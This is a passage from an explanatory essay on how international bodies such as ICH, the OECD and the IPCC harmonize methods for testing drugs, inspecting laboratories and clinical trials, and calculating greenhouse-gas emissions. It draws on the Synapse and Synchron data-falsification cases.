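Regulators have their own reasons to conform. If a regulator demands an extra year of animal tests, companies may launch their drugs elsewhere first. The United States could perhaps set different requirements, because no large company wants to miss its market, but a small country that did so might wait years for a drug or never get it. Adopting shared rules also saves a regulator with few staff the work of writing its own. The choice of method is therefore mostly a coordination problem.

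Membership rules add some pressure to adopt the guidelines. An authority that wants to join must already have implemented three "Tier 1" guidelines, which cover stability testing (Q1), the manufacture of active ingredients (Q7) and Good Clinical Practice (E6). It must then plan how to implement five "Tier 2" guidelines within five years. Three of these cover side-effect reporting, one covers a shared dictionary of medical terms, and one covers a common format for applications. The remaining guidelines make up Tier 3, which new members should implement as soon as they can.

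In return, members get a vote on guidelines that their companies must follow anyway if they export. When ICH surveyed regulators in 2024, Nigeria and South Africa were still observers but had already implemented the stability and clinical-practice guidelines. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2025) reports that both became members in November 2025. A member that falls behind in implementing guidelines risks losing its eligibility for election to ICH's management committee.

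### What the surveys measured

ICH has checked three times whether regulators do what they agreed to. It hired the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a British research group owned by the data company Clarivate, to question regulators and drug companies. The regulators said which guidelines they had implemented and whether they applied them. The companies described their experience with those regulators, and the researchers compared the two accounts.

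The surveys distinguish between implementation, adequate implementation and adherence. "Implementation" means that a regulator declares that it has finished adopting a guideline, usually by publishing the guideline. "Adequate implementation" means that the regulator made no changes to the guideline, or only justified changes that do not add to the regulatory burden. "Adherence" means that it consistently applies all relevant parts of the guideline in practice. If a regulator publishes S4 but its reviewers keep asking for 12-month dog studies, it has implemented the guideline without adhering to it.

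| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulators covered** | 15 | 10 | 19 |
| **Companies taking part** | 32 | 30 | 26 |
| **Newer members' score on Tier 2 guidelines** | 47% | 64% | 73% |
| **Newer members' score on Tier 3 guidelines** | not studied | 70% | 79% |

The first survey found that regulators had mostly adopted guidelines unchanged. Brennan (2019), in *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry*, reports that observers made changes most often and founding regulators least often. Every regulator that had made changes considered them justified. Regulators all said they were following the guidelines they had implemented, and companies generally agreed or had too little experience to judge.

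In 2021 some regulators were slow to adopt the medical dictionary and the electronic format for side-effect reports. *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021) lists several reasons, including a lack of staff or other capacity, conflicts with local rules and failure to understand the guideline. Better training could fix some of these problems, and none suggests that regulators were trying to gain an advantage by breaking the agreement.

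By 2024 the newer members' score on the Tier 2 guidelines had risen to 73%, but it isn't entirely clear what this figure measures. ICH's summary, reproduced in GMP Publishing's *ICH*, calls it "implementation and adherence," while Eglovitch (2024), in *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*, calls it implementation alone. It can't be a simple average of the ten regulators' scores, because the summary puts nine of them at 80% or higher and the tenth at 40%, which would average at least 76%.

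The membership also changed between surveys. The 2021 survey covered six newer members: Brazil, China, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey. The 2024 survey added Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom had followed ICH guidelines for decades as part of the EU, so adding it could have raised the group's score without any regulator changing what it did. Some of the rise is probably real, though, because ICH attributes the improvement in Tier 2 to wider use of the two guidelines that had lagged in 2021, and the improvement in Tier 3 to progress in Brazil, China and Turkey.

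The 2024 results show a wide gap between implementing guidelines and adhering to them, even among the regulators that have belonged longest, those of the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. These five had implemented between 86% and 100% of a selected group of Tier 3 guidelines, but fully adhered to only 28% to 86% of them.

The situation is probably better than that suggests, because the four guidelines with the lowest scores all dated from 2022, and some regulators and companies may have had little chance to use them. The selection may also have been small, since 86% and 28% are close to six-sevenths and two-sevenths. That would fit a list of seven guidelines, on which each would be worth 14 points. The range describes how regulators handled a few recent guidelines and cannot be generalized to all ICH guidelines. The European Medicines Agency's *International Council on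 Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* cites the same survey as showing that EU authorities adequately implement and adhere to the guidelines.

Comparing two accounts is better than asking regulators to assess themselves, since a company that had to run an unexpected study will remember it. But companies have much less reason to complain when a regulator asks for too little. A regulator that adds a burdensome test also fails the definition of adequate implementation, even if the test makes patients safer. This is reasonable, since ICH was founded to remove extra national tests, but it makes the surveys better at detecting regulators who demand too much than regulators who have become lax.

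The surveys also cover only how regulators behave. A regulator could score 100% while a company in its territory invents data, so regulators also inspect clinical trials.

### Did harmonization lower the standard for cancer tests?

A common test can be weaker than the tests it replaces. The sociologists John Abraham and Rachel Ballinger argued in 2012 that ICH had weakened the tests companies run to find out whether a drug causes cancer. They pointed out that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States already asked for much the same studies, which lasted most of an animal's life and used two rodent species, usually rats and mice. S4 was a compromise between regions with different rules, but on their account the cancer tests already differed little, and regulators used harmonization to ask for less.

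ICH's 1997 cancer guideline, S1B, lets companies replace the two-year mouse study with a six-month study in mice genetically altered, for example, to develop tumors sooner. Abraham and Ballinger argued that regulators had let the industry shape how these new tests were validated, and that this put commercial interests ahead of public health.

Critics are right that the guidelines reduced testing. ICH counts this reduction as an achievement, because the standard mouse study used at least 500 animals for two years and the new one uses fewer than half as many for six months. Regulators did not gain the final say over guidelines until 2012, which also supports the critics' concern about industry's influence.

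But the earlier rules differed in some respects, and the claim that they were already alike is stronger for the number of species than for the dose. Cancer testing was the first safety topic that ICH took up, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline S1* (2013), and the discussions also covered which drugs need a study and how high the doses should be. Companies had been giving animals enormous doses to reach the most the animals could tolerate. ICH introduced an alternative limit based on 25 times the exposure expected in patients.

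Running fewer tests does not necessarily make patients less safe. Rats sometimes develop tumors through biological processes that do not occur in people, or only at doses far above what any patient would take, and these false alarms can delay or stop a useful drug. Dropping a two-year study does not put patients at greater risk if its result would not change the regulator's decision. The dispute is largely about how often that is the case, and for many years the evidence came from looking back at finished studies.

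Some of that evidence looked impressive. In 2011, Frank Sistare and colleagues reviewed 182 compounds for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in shorter rat studies, disturbed hormones, and damage to genes. Of the compounds with none of these signs, 82% caused no tumors in the two-year rat study. The researchers judged the tumors caused by the other 18% to be of doubtful relevance to people. A later analysis of 289 drugs reported that pharmacology and tissue changes could identify 92% of the compounds that did not cause cancer in rats and 98% of those that did.

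However, predictions about past results can easily seem more accurate than they are, because an analyst who already knows which drugs caused tumors may notice warning signs that would have seemed unimportant at the time. ICH's experts therefore decided to test the idea on studies whose results nobody yet knew.

### Predicting what the rats would show

Bourcier, McGovern, Cavaliero and colleagues (2024), in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, describe the trial from the regulators' side. Between 2013 and 2017, companies that were about to begin a two-year rat study, or had already begun one, submitted a prediction of what it would find. They based it on what the drug does in the body, whether it affects hormones or the immune system, whether it damages genes, and what shorter animal studies had shown. Each company also placed its drug in one of four categories:

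| Category | Expected cancer risk | Is the rat study worth doing? |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Likely in people | No, because the drug would carry a warning anyway |
| **2** | Uncertain | Yes |
| **3a** | Likely in rats, but through a process that does not matter in people | No |
| **3b** | Unlikely in both rats and people | No |

Regulators reviewed each submission independently without knowing the company or the drug. The American, European and Japanese agencies took part from the start, and the Canadian and Swiss agencies joined later. When a rat study was finished, the regulators judged its result without seeing the prediction, then compared the two.

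The safeguards had one weak point, because a company could see some results before submitting its prediction. The deadline was at first 18 months after the rats began receiving the drug, then 14 months, and 60% of the predictions came in months 13 to 18. By then some rats would probably have died, and a company could have examined them for tumors. The rules forbade using such interim results, but the regulators had limited means of knowing whether a company had looked. They excluded one submission because it contained interim data.

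Companies submitted 49 predictions. Besides the excluded one, three never received a matching rat report, which left 45 drugs from 22 companies. The companies put 31 of these drugs in category 3a or 3b, meaning they thought the rat study would add nothing. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of those cases, and every regulator wanted the rat study in the other seven.

| Category, where at least one regulator agreed | Drugs | Tumors caused by the drug | No such tumors | Unclear |
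|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3a (tumors expected in rats)** | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **3b (no tumors expected)** | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Only 1 of the 12 drugs in category 3b, which were predicted not to cause tumors, clearly caused cancer in rats. Predictions of tumors were much less accurate, since only 4 of the 12 drugs in category 3a clearly caused any. The earlier analysis had reported 98% success in identifying rat carcinogens. That rate is not directly comparable with 4 out of 12, because companies chose which drugs to submit and category 3a means only that tumors are likely, but the drop shows why it was worth making predictions in advance.

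The one clear failure in category 3b involved cancer of the uterus, at doses not far above those patients would receive. In an earlier six-month study, treated rats had much heavier uteruses than normal, but neither the company nor the regulators recognized this as a warning sign. Bourcier and colleagues now recommend further investigation of any unexplained changes in the weight of reproductive organs.

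One failure in 12 is not a reliable estimate of how often the method will miss a rat carcinogen. Even if the 12 drugs had been a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 38%. But companies chose which drugs to submit, and ICH had especially encouraged them to send those for which they considered the rat study unnecessary.

The regulators concluded that companies could safely have skipped 12 of the 45 rat studies (27%), because in each case the company and every regulator had agreed beforehand that the study would add nothing. In August 2022, ICH added an addendum to S1B, called S1B(R1), that allows a company to argue from existing evidence that its drug does not need a two-year rat study.

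This answers part of Abraham and Ballinger's charge by showing that regulators did not simply accept what the industry wanted. They unanimously rejected seven of the industry's 31 claims that a rat study was unnecessary, disagreed among themselves about 12 more, and spent years collecting evidence before they changed the guideline. But this evidence concerned rats and came well after the 1997 decision on mice, so it can't show whether that decision was sound.

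It also cannot show that the new approach protects people, because the researchers compared the predictions with tumors in rats and had no data on cancer in patients. Regulators still had to judge whether a rat tumor mattered to people. One drug in category 3a, for example, produced leukemia and a type of thyroid tumor that nobody had predicted. The regulators decided that this did not change their view of the human risk, because the tumors appeared at 66 and 72 times the exposure of patients. They may well be right, but a skeptic could object that almost any result in category 3a would have counted as reassuring, since tumors of the expected kind would confirm the prediction and an absence of tumors would be good news.

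The regulators and companies sometimes interpreted the same rat study differently. Companies reported that 31 of the 45 studies showed no tumors caused by the drug. The regulators agreed about 24 of these and considered the other seven unclear. In one study, rats on the highest dose had more pancreatic tumors than usual, but the difference was not statistically significant. The regulators did not accept the company's conclusion that this result was negative.

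Regulators also disagreed with one another. At least one regulator thought the rat study unnecessary for 24 of the drugs, but they were unanimous about only 12 of these. Bourcier and colleagues point out that companies will be able to answer regulators' questions more fully in ordinary practice than they could during the study, which may bring opinions closer together. Until then, a company that wants to sell its drug everywhere may have to run the rat study because a single regulator insists on it. In the 2024 survey, S1B(R1) was one of the guidelines that regulators implemented and followed least, among both founding and newer members.

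## Why are drug studies inspected when the methods are agreed?

When regulators compared companies' predictions with the results of 45 rat studies, they relied on the companies' reports. They had to trust that each laboratory had kept the rats for two years, given them the stated doses and examined them for tumors.

An agreed test guideline covers how to do a drug study, including which species to use and for how long. An inspector checks whether the laboratory followed the guideline and whether its records support its report. Inspection is still needed because a report can match the guideline perfectly even if the laboratory invented the numbers.

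### Fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test

The rules that inspectors of animal studies now enforce grew out of a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a private testing company in Illinois. Charles River Laboratories (2025), another testing company, estimates that Industrial Bio-Test conducted 35–40% of American toxicology studies from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s.

The laboratory reported a 24-month rat study of trichlorocarbanilide, an antibacterial agent that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for soaps and lotions on the basis of the laboratory's reports. According to the later indictment, many of the rats had been in the study for much less time, and the report understated how many had died. An assistant toxicologist testified that in studies of other chemicals, staff had not recorded the rats' weights for some periods and his superior had made up the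 missing figures. Animal caretakers said that dead rats were replaced with live ones without any note in the records.

The FDA found inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies in 1976. In 1983, a federal court in Chicago convicted three of the laboratory's former staff of fraud. *USA Population Safety at Risk*, from RQA, a professional association for research quality, reports that a wider FDA survey found such problems at other companies.

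A better test method would not have prevented this. The FDA instead wrote rules for running a laboratory, called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which took effect in June 1979. The Environmental Protection Agency's first version, for pesticides and other chemicals, dates from 1984.

Under GLP, one named person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study and signs its written plan. The laboratory keeps its raw data, meaning the original records of what staff observed, such as a handwritten weight or a printout from a balance. People who play no part in the study check that it follows the rules.

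An inspector at a compliant laboratory can pick one rat from the final report and trace its weight back to the entry made on the day it was weighed. OECD (2015) calls this "traceability" and says it lets inspectors audit a study long after it has ended.

GLP does not cover a study's scientific design. A laboratory could follow every rule and still use too few rats to detect an effect, so regulators need test guidelines as well.

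### Accepting studies from other countries

A regulator in Germany can't easily visit every laboratory in Japan whose studies it receives. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, addresses this through a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. It covers safety tests of chemicals, pesticides, medicines, cosmetics and food additives, but not studies in people. If a laboratory in one participating country follows the OECD's test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), regulators in the others must accept its study for assessment and cannot ask for a repeat.

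There are more than 160 test guidelines. Each country also inspects its own laboratories, and inspectors from other countries evaluate those inspections. Only some of these obligations are legally binding. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) and *Décision-Recommandation du Conseil sur le respect des principes de bonnes pratiques* (1989) set out the main ones.

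| What a country is asked to do | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Accept, for assessment, studies done elsewhere under the test guidelines and GLP | Binding |
| Apply the test guidelines and GLP in its own testing | Recommended |
| Monitor its laboratories through inspections and audits of studies | Binding, if they carry out such tests |
| Follow the OECD's detailed guides to inspection | Recommended |
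| Recognize another country's assurance that a laboratory complied with GLP | Binding, if that country meets its own monitoring duties |
| Approve the product | No obligation |

Accepting foreign studies is compulsory, while using the agreed methods is only recommended. Laboratories already have a good reason to use the methods, since their studies might otherwise be worthless abroad. A government has more to gain by refusing foreign studies, because requiring them to be repeated at home would bring work to its own laboratories and delay foreign competitors. In Stein's terms, using the methods is closer to coordination and accepting the results is closer to collaboration, so it makes sense that the binding rule applies to acceptance.

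Countries can also make the recommended parts compulsory at home. The United Kingdom legally requires compliance with GLP, according to MHRA's *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), by an inspector at the British medicines regulator.

The 1989 act distinguishes inspecting a laboratory from auditing a study. In an inspection, officials examine how the laboratory is organized, review its procedures and interview its senior technical staff. In an audit, they compare the raw data with the report to check that the laboratory reported its data accurately and followed its plan. Inspectors must have no financial interest in the laboratory, the study or the company paying for it.

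The OECD checks each country's inspectors, normally every ten years, by sending two or three inspectors from other countries to watch an entire inspection, including the audits. The team reports to a working group of national monitoring authorities. This gives regulators some evidence about one another's standards. But standards can change a lot in ten years, and inspectors will probably be unusually thorough when they know foreign colleagues are watching.

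Countries outside the OECD can join, but they must accept other countries' studies before anyone has to accept theirs. The OECD must first evaluate their inspectors. By November 2015, Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa had gained full recognition. Recognition is limited to the products a country monitors. If it inspects only laboratories that test industrial chemicals, other countries need not accept its pesticide studies.

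A regulator that has to accept a study can still interpret it as it sees fit, ask for more tests or ban the product. The system therefore lets each country decide what risk is acceptable, as ICH does. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

### How inspectors check a clinical trial

The OECD system excludes studies in people, so drug regulators check those separately under Good Clinical Practice (GCP). At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the committee that assesses human medicines can request an inspection of a trial, and inspectors from the EU's national authorities carry it out.

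Some inspections are routine, while others are "for cause," prompted by a concern. Inspectors may visit a hospital or clinic that treated patients, the company sponsoring the trial, or a contract research organization, which runs trials or analyzes samples for other companies. They look at training records, equipment, contracts and computer systems, then compare individual results in the original records with those the company submitted.

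Suppose a trial of a blood-pressure drug accepts only patients with a reading of at least 150. One patient's reading is 152 in the submitted data but 146 in the nurse's note from that day. The nurse may have taken a second reading and written it on a sheet that the clinic has since lost. Someone may have mistyped the figure, or changed it deliberately to get the patient into the trial. A computer system that logs every change would help the inspector tell these explanations apart. Without such a log, the inspector may be able to conclude only that the number is unreliable.

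Inspectors then grade each problem as critical if it harms participants or undermines the data, major if it might do so, and minor if it is unlikely to do either. The organization can respond, and the committee considers the outcome when it decides whether to recommend the drug.

EMA's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2025) covers inspections of 67 sites, 52 routine and 15 for cause. It leaves out minor findings.

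| Type of site | Sites inspected | Major findings | Critical findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals and clinics** | 42 | 164 | 1 |
| **Sponsors** | 18 | 144 | 8 |
| **Contract research organizations** | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| **Laboratories analyzing samples** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 67 | 324 | 11 |

Inspectors made an average of five major or critical findings per site, most of them about records and oversight. The largest groups were missing or badly kept trial documents (41), problems with original patient records (38), inadequate monitoring by the sponsor (35) and poor data management (27). In some trials, for example, the sponsor's monitors had no direct access to the electronic health records they were supposed to check.

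EMA sorts findings by subject, not intent, so these figures do not show how many problems were deliberate. A mismatch between a patient's record and the submitted data would fall into the same category whether someone had made a mistake or falsified the data.

The figures also cannot be used to estimate how common problems are in clinical trials generally, because the committee did not choose the sites at random. Fourteen of the 15 for-cause inspections were in Asia, so a comparison of findings by region would partly reflect where regulators already had suspicions. The 67 inspections are also a small fraction of those European inspectors carry out, since national authorities have their own programs.

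### Synapse Labs

A company that wants to sell a generic version of an existing medicine usually runs a bioequivalence study instead of repeating the original trials in patients. Volunteers take both versions and give a series of blood samples. The company then calculates the ratio between the average amounts of the drug in the blood from each version. The 90% confidence interval for this ratio must normally lie between 80% and 125%.

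Synapse Labs, a contract research organization in Pune, India, ran such studies for many companies. Spanish inspectors examined it remotely in 2020 and 2022. According to EMA's *Assessment report* (2024), they made five critical findings and one major one. Four of the critical findings concerned weak control over computer systems and data. The fifth was that in more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018, multiple pairs of volunteers had overlapping blood-level curves, as though someone had reused one person's results for another.

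A single match might be a coincidence, because a study with 40 volunteers has 780 possible pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2) and some will look alike. Repeated matches across many studies are harder to explain as coincidence. Some companies suggested that the volunteers had similar metabolisms because they were related or of the same race. The committee replied that this could not produce exactly the same blood levels over time.

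Synapse acknowledged most of the inspectors' findings and failed to rule out intentional misrepresentation, but the inspectors did not prove fraud. The company later disputed the inspection's validity, and the Spanish authority answered that nothing in Synapse's response changed the outcome.

Spain asked EMA in June 2023 to review every medicine that relied on Synapse's studies. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) gives the total as more than 400, including some still awaiting approval. The number is high partly because many companies sell versions of the same drug. For an HIV treatment combining abacavir and lamivudine, EMA listed 15 license holders, several of them in the same corporate groups.

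The committee asked the companies for other evidence that their medicines were equivalent to the originals. About 35 medicines had enough. For one metformin product, Synapse had tested only the middle strength and another laboratory had tested the highest and lowest, which was enough under EMA's rules. The makers of some sitagliptin tablets submitted new studies. In December 2023, the committee recommended that regulators suspend or refuse to approve the rest.

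Companies defending their medicines pointed out that inspectors from several EU countries, Britain and the United States had previously found Synapse compliant. The committee replied that those inspections might have missed serious violations. This is reasonable, because inspectors can check only a sample of a laboratory's work. Suppose a laboratory has run 100 studies, 10 of them false, and inspectors audit three at random. Even if they recognize every false study they audit, there is a 73% chance that they will find none.

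Some companies also reanalyzed their data with software that looks for copied curves, and found overlaps in only two studies. The committee considered this insufficient because the laboratory's whole system for protecting data had failed. Software that finds duplicates can miss other kinds of false results, and it might not catch a copied curve if someone had slightly altered each number.

Finally, companies argued that patients had reported no unusual problems. EMA's *Synapse* confirms that there was no evidence that any of the medicines had caused harm or failed to work. But doctors might not notice if a generic delivered somewhat less of a drug than the original, because they could easily blame a patient's poor progress on the disease. The committee also doubted that systems for reporting side effects would detect such a difference.

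The decision was hard on companies whose own studies may have been sound, and patients could lose a medicine that worked. National authorities could therefore postpone a suspension for up to two years if a medicine was critical in their country, for example because there was no alternative. Companies had to supply new data for such medicines within one year. An official at the British regulator urged patients to keep taking their medicines, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA committee recommends suspension of almost 400 medicines owing to flawed studies*.

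Several companies asked the committee to reconsider. In March 2024 it cleared one more medicine and otherwise upheld its recommendation. One group, which sold the antipsychotic olanzapine, submitted a study from another laboratory too late for the first review, so the committee could not consider it. The European Commission issued a legally binding decision in May 2024.

### Synchron and the cost of treating problems as isolated

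A similar case involved Synchron Research Services, a contract research organization in Ahmedabad, India. The FDA inspected it in November 2019 and analyzed data from its studies. In 2021, the FDA concluded that Synchron was "responsible for the creation of false data" and said companies had to repeat all its studies. This conclusion was stronger than the one the Spanish inspectors reached about Synapse.

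EMA's *Assessment report* (2022) describes two suspicious patterns. One is overlapping blood-level curves, as at Synapse. The other is groups of volunteers in which the ratio of generic to original is mostly above or mostly below 1. This might happen if someone noticed halfway through that a study was failing and altered the later results to compensate. For example, if the ratio averaged 1.30 in the first 20 volunteers and someone altered the results of the next 20 to average 0.77, the overall average would be about 1.00 (ratios are normally averaged geometrically).

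European inspectors had found similar problems at Synchron in 2005 and 2009 but treated them as isolated cases, and regulators rejected only the affected studies. Five EU countries asked for a full review in January 2022, after the FDA's conclusion. EMA's *Synchron Research Service* reports that the committee recommended suspending about 100 medicines and allowed about 20 to stay on the market because other data supported them.

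One company offered a study that compared its amoxicillin with the original product sold in Australia. The committee rejected the study because EU law requires a comparison with the original sold in the EU. So two regulators can agree on how to run a bioequivalence study and still not be able to use the same result, because they require different products for comparison.

### Which problems do shared methods reduce?

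Shared methods mainly reduce honest errors. For example, a laboratory that measures drugs in blood checks its method on samples with a known concentration, so it is likely to notice a faulty instrument. Several companies that had relied on Synchron for torasemide, a diuretic, submitted a study from another laboratory instead. That laboratory had tested its method at four concentrations, from 25 to 6,000 nanograms per milliliter, and EMA's experts could use these and other checks to judge whether the method was accurate enough.

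Poor records are a different problem, because the result may be correct even though nobody can confirm it. A guideline on how long to feed rats a drug does little about this, but GLP and GCP require laboratories and clinics to keep original data and document changes. The 2024 inspections suggest that many sites struggle to meet these requirements even when they know inspectors may come.

Agreed methods offer little protection against falsification. They may even help a dishonest laboratory, which knows that its ratio has to fall between 80% and 125%. But studies with similar designs are easier to compare, which helps analysts search for copied results. Good records also help, because someone who invents a result must also invent consistent notes, printouts and computer logs to support it.

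The categories overlap in practice. At Industrial Bio-Test, missing weight records gave staff a reason and an opportunity to make numbers up. An inspector who finds a gap in the records often can't tell which kind of problem caused it, and regulators don't always need to know. EMA's committee rejected Synapse's studies because they were unreliable, without deciding whether anyone had lied.

### Limited coverage and reliance on other inspectors

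Inspections take a lot of skilled labor. Each of the 67 that EMA reported for 2024 involved inspectors from at least two countries. That year, EMA and the national authorities mapped their capacity to inspect clinical trials and bioequivalence studies, identified gaps and made more training a priority. Remote inspections save travel, and one was enough to uncover the problems at Synapse, but inspectors still have to go through the data.

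When inspections are rare, deterrence depends heavily on the penalty for a laboratory that is caught. If inspectors detect one false study in 50, the penalty must exceed 50 times the gain to make honesty the better choice, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example on concealment. Rejecting only the false study, as regulators did with Synchron in 2005 and 2009, costs the laboratory roughly what it hoped to gain. Rejecting all its studies can put it out of business. It also gives drug companies a reason to check a laboratory carefully before hiring it, because they can lose their licenses over false data in another client's study.

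Regulators can also cover more sites by relying on inspectors in other countries. Under the OECD system, the monitoring authority in a laboratory's own country normally inspects it on behalf of all participating countries. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* lists a reduced need to inspect foreign test facilities among the system's benefits. For trials in people, EMA and the FDA have cooperated on inspections since 2009, and the Japanese regulator later joined them. In 2024, EMA and the FDA carried out two joint inspections, and the FDA observed two others.

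How safely regulators can rely on each other's inspections depends on what those inspections found. Europe's response to Synchron relied largely on an American inspection and data analysis, which led to action that two earlier European inspections had not. A well-documented finding of false data is strong evidence in any country, but a clean inspection is much weaker evidence, as Synapse's record shows. A clean result does not become stronger evidence when ten other countries accept it without inspecting for themselves.

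## How do countries calculate emissions in a comparable way?

Governments calculate most of their countries' greenhouse-gas emissions from things they already count, such as coal sold or cattle owned, because nobody collects and weighs the gas from every car, boiler and cow. Most emissions figures therefore have no original measurement that an inspector could check, unlike a rat's weight in a drug study. Governments record the results in a national inventory, which lists emissions by source and by year, along with removals, such as the carbon dioxide (CO2) that growing forests absorb.

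The methods come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body better known for its reports on climate science. The most common method, as IPCC (2008) explains in a primer on its guidelines, is a multiplication:

Emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data describe how much of an activity people did, such as how much coal they burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas each unit of the activity gives off.

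Suppose a country's power plants burn about 39,000 tonnes of ordinary bituminous coal, which contains 1,000 terajoules of energy. The default factor for this coal in the IPCC's 2006 guidelines is 94.6 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which reuses the figure in rules for companies that monitor their own emissions. The plants therefore emit 1,000 × 94.6, or 94,600 tonnes of CO2.

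Both inputs are uncertain. Suppose the energy figure could be off by 5% and the emission factor by 7%. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the product is roughly √(5² + 7²), or about 8.6%, which gives a range of about 86,500 to 102,700 tonnes. The combined uncertainty is less than the sum of the two, 12%, because both errors are unlikely to be large and in the same direction at once.

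Many national statistics come without a margin of error, so experts often have to estimate one using their own judgment. A training course for people who review inventories under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change warns them not to assume that different countries' uncertainty analyses are comparable (UNFCCC, 2023).

### Defaults and national factors

Coal varies from mine to mine, so countries can replace the default factor with their own. *The Netherlands' list of fuels and standard CO2 emission factors* (Zijlema, 2026) gives 92.7 tonnes per terajoule for the same type of coal, and Aarhus University gives 94.13 for coal burned in large Danish power plants. For the same 1,000 terajoules, the Dutch factor yields 1,900 tonnes (2%) less CO2 than the default.

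The gap grows if a country knows only the weight of its coal and has to convert that weight to energy. The default conversion factor is 25.8 terajoules per thousand tonnes, while the Dutch figure is 24.3. For 40,000 tonnes of coal, the defaults give about 97,600 tonnes of CO2 and the Dutch figures give about 90,100. A country that burned coal identical to the Dutch coal but used the defaults would report 8% more.

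A government could develop national factors only where it expected them to lower its total. The Dutch list does not fit that pattern, since its factor for gasoline is 72.2, about 4% higher than the default of 69.3.

The IPCC sorts methods into three levels of complexity, called tiers. Tier 1 generally combines available statistics with default factors, so every country should be able to use it. Tier 2 requires information specific to the country, such as the carbon content of its coal. Tier 3 usually involves detailed modelling. The higher tiers are generally more accurate but cost more.

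### Why methane leaks are harder

Emissions from coal are relatively easy to estimate because nearly all the carbon in it becomes CO2, and power companies keep good records of a fuel they have to pay for. Under the reporting rules, countries are also asked to estimate CO2 from fuel by a second, simpler method and publish the comparison, which can expose gaps in the data.

Billing records don't include gas that leaks from pipes. A loose valve can leak methane for months before anyone notices, and two fields that produce the same amount of gas can leak very different amounts. A single default emission factor may therefore be very inaccurate for a particular country.

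Suppose countries A and B each produce 10 million tonnes of natural gas, treated here as pure methane. A applies a default leakage rate of 1% and reports 100,000 tonnes of methane. B sends crews with detectors to its wells and pipelines, finds a rate of 2%, and reports 200,000 tonnes. A tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2 in national totals, so B reports 2.8 million tonnes more CO2 equivalent than A. A may still be leaking more than B, because it has not measured its own leakage.

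Both countries can be following the rules. If country A cannot afford a better method, it may use Tier 1 even for a major source, as long as it explains why.

A's method also hides progress. If A repaired every pipe, its reported leakage would still be 1% of production, so it could lower its reported emissions only by producing less gas. Under the IPCC guidelines, a country therefore has good reason to change a method that doesn't reflect efforts to cut emissions. But a government that suspects its real leakage rate is above the default has little incentive to pay for a survey that would raise its reported emissions. Adopting the IPCC's methods is mostly a coordination problem, but choosing among the permitted tiers can create some of the temptations of a collaboration problem.

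### Deciding where accuracy matters most

No country has the resources to use the best method for everything. *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and colleagues, 2019) explains how to set priorities by identifying key categories, which are the sources and sinks (which remove gas from the air) that strongly affect the national total, its trend or its uncertainty.

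To find the key categories by size, a country ranks its sources from largest to smallest and adds them up until it reaches 95% of emissions. In an exercise from the UNFCCC course, nitrous oxide from road traffic brings the running total to 94.8%, and CO2 from other transport brings it to 95.3%. Both are key categories, but the next item, CO2 from turning forest into cropland, is not, because the total has already passed 95%.

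For each source, the guidelines provide a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to a suitable method. If methane from cattle digestion is a key category, for example, the tree normally leads to Tier 2 or 3.

The ranking depends on how finely a country divides its sources. If a country listed its cattle separately for each of 40 districts, every entry might rank too low to count. Goodwin and colleagues therefore advise against splitting sources that share the same method and emission factor.

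### Five principles

The IPCC judges the quality of an inventory by five principles. The UNFCCC course teaches them with examples of what can go wrong:

| Principle | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Outsiders can see how the country reached its figures | The country gives no source for its data on fuel used to make cement |
| **Accuracy** | As far as anyone can judge, estimates are neither too high nor too low | A mostly warm country uses a factor for cool climates to estimate CO2 from farmed soils |
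| **Consistency** | Differences between years reflect real changes in emissions | The country uses Tier 1 for lead production until 2000 and Tier 2 afterwards |
| **Completeness** | The inventory covers all relevant sources, sinks and gases | The country leaves out nitrous oxide from pig manure in 2015 |
| **Comparability** | Countries sort their emissions into the same categories | The country lists all emissions from steelmaking under energy, including those from the industrial process itself |

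A country often has to recalculate past years to keep its figures consistent. Suppose a country reported 100 million tonnes for 1990 and 90 million for 2024, a cut of 10%. New research then shows that the correct emission factor is 10% lower than the one the country used for both years. If it corrected only the 2024 figure, it would report 81 million tonnes and appear to have cut emissions by 19%. If it corrected both, the figures would be 90 million and 81 million, and the cut would still be 10%.

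If an emission factor has the same error every year, the error affects a country's measured progress toward a percentage target less than it affects the total. When data for earlier years are missing, countries can estimate them by approved methods, such as interpolating between two years for which they have figures.

Comparable totals also require conventions for which emissions each country counts. CO2 from road vehicles counts in the country that sold the fuel, so a driver who fills up in Luxembourg and drives around Germany adds to Luxembourg's total. Countries report emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping separately and leave them out of their national totals. These conventions help prevent two countries from counting the same tonne, though they don't necessarily assign emissions to the country most responsible for them.

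### Who writes the methods and who requires them

The IPCC writes the methods, but only the governments that have joined the climate treaties can require countries to use them. In the 1992 UNFCCC, these governments promised to publish inventories using "comparable methodologies" that they would agree on together, and they later chose the IPCC's.

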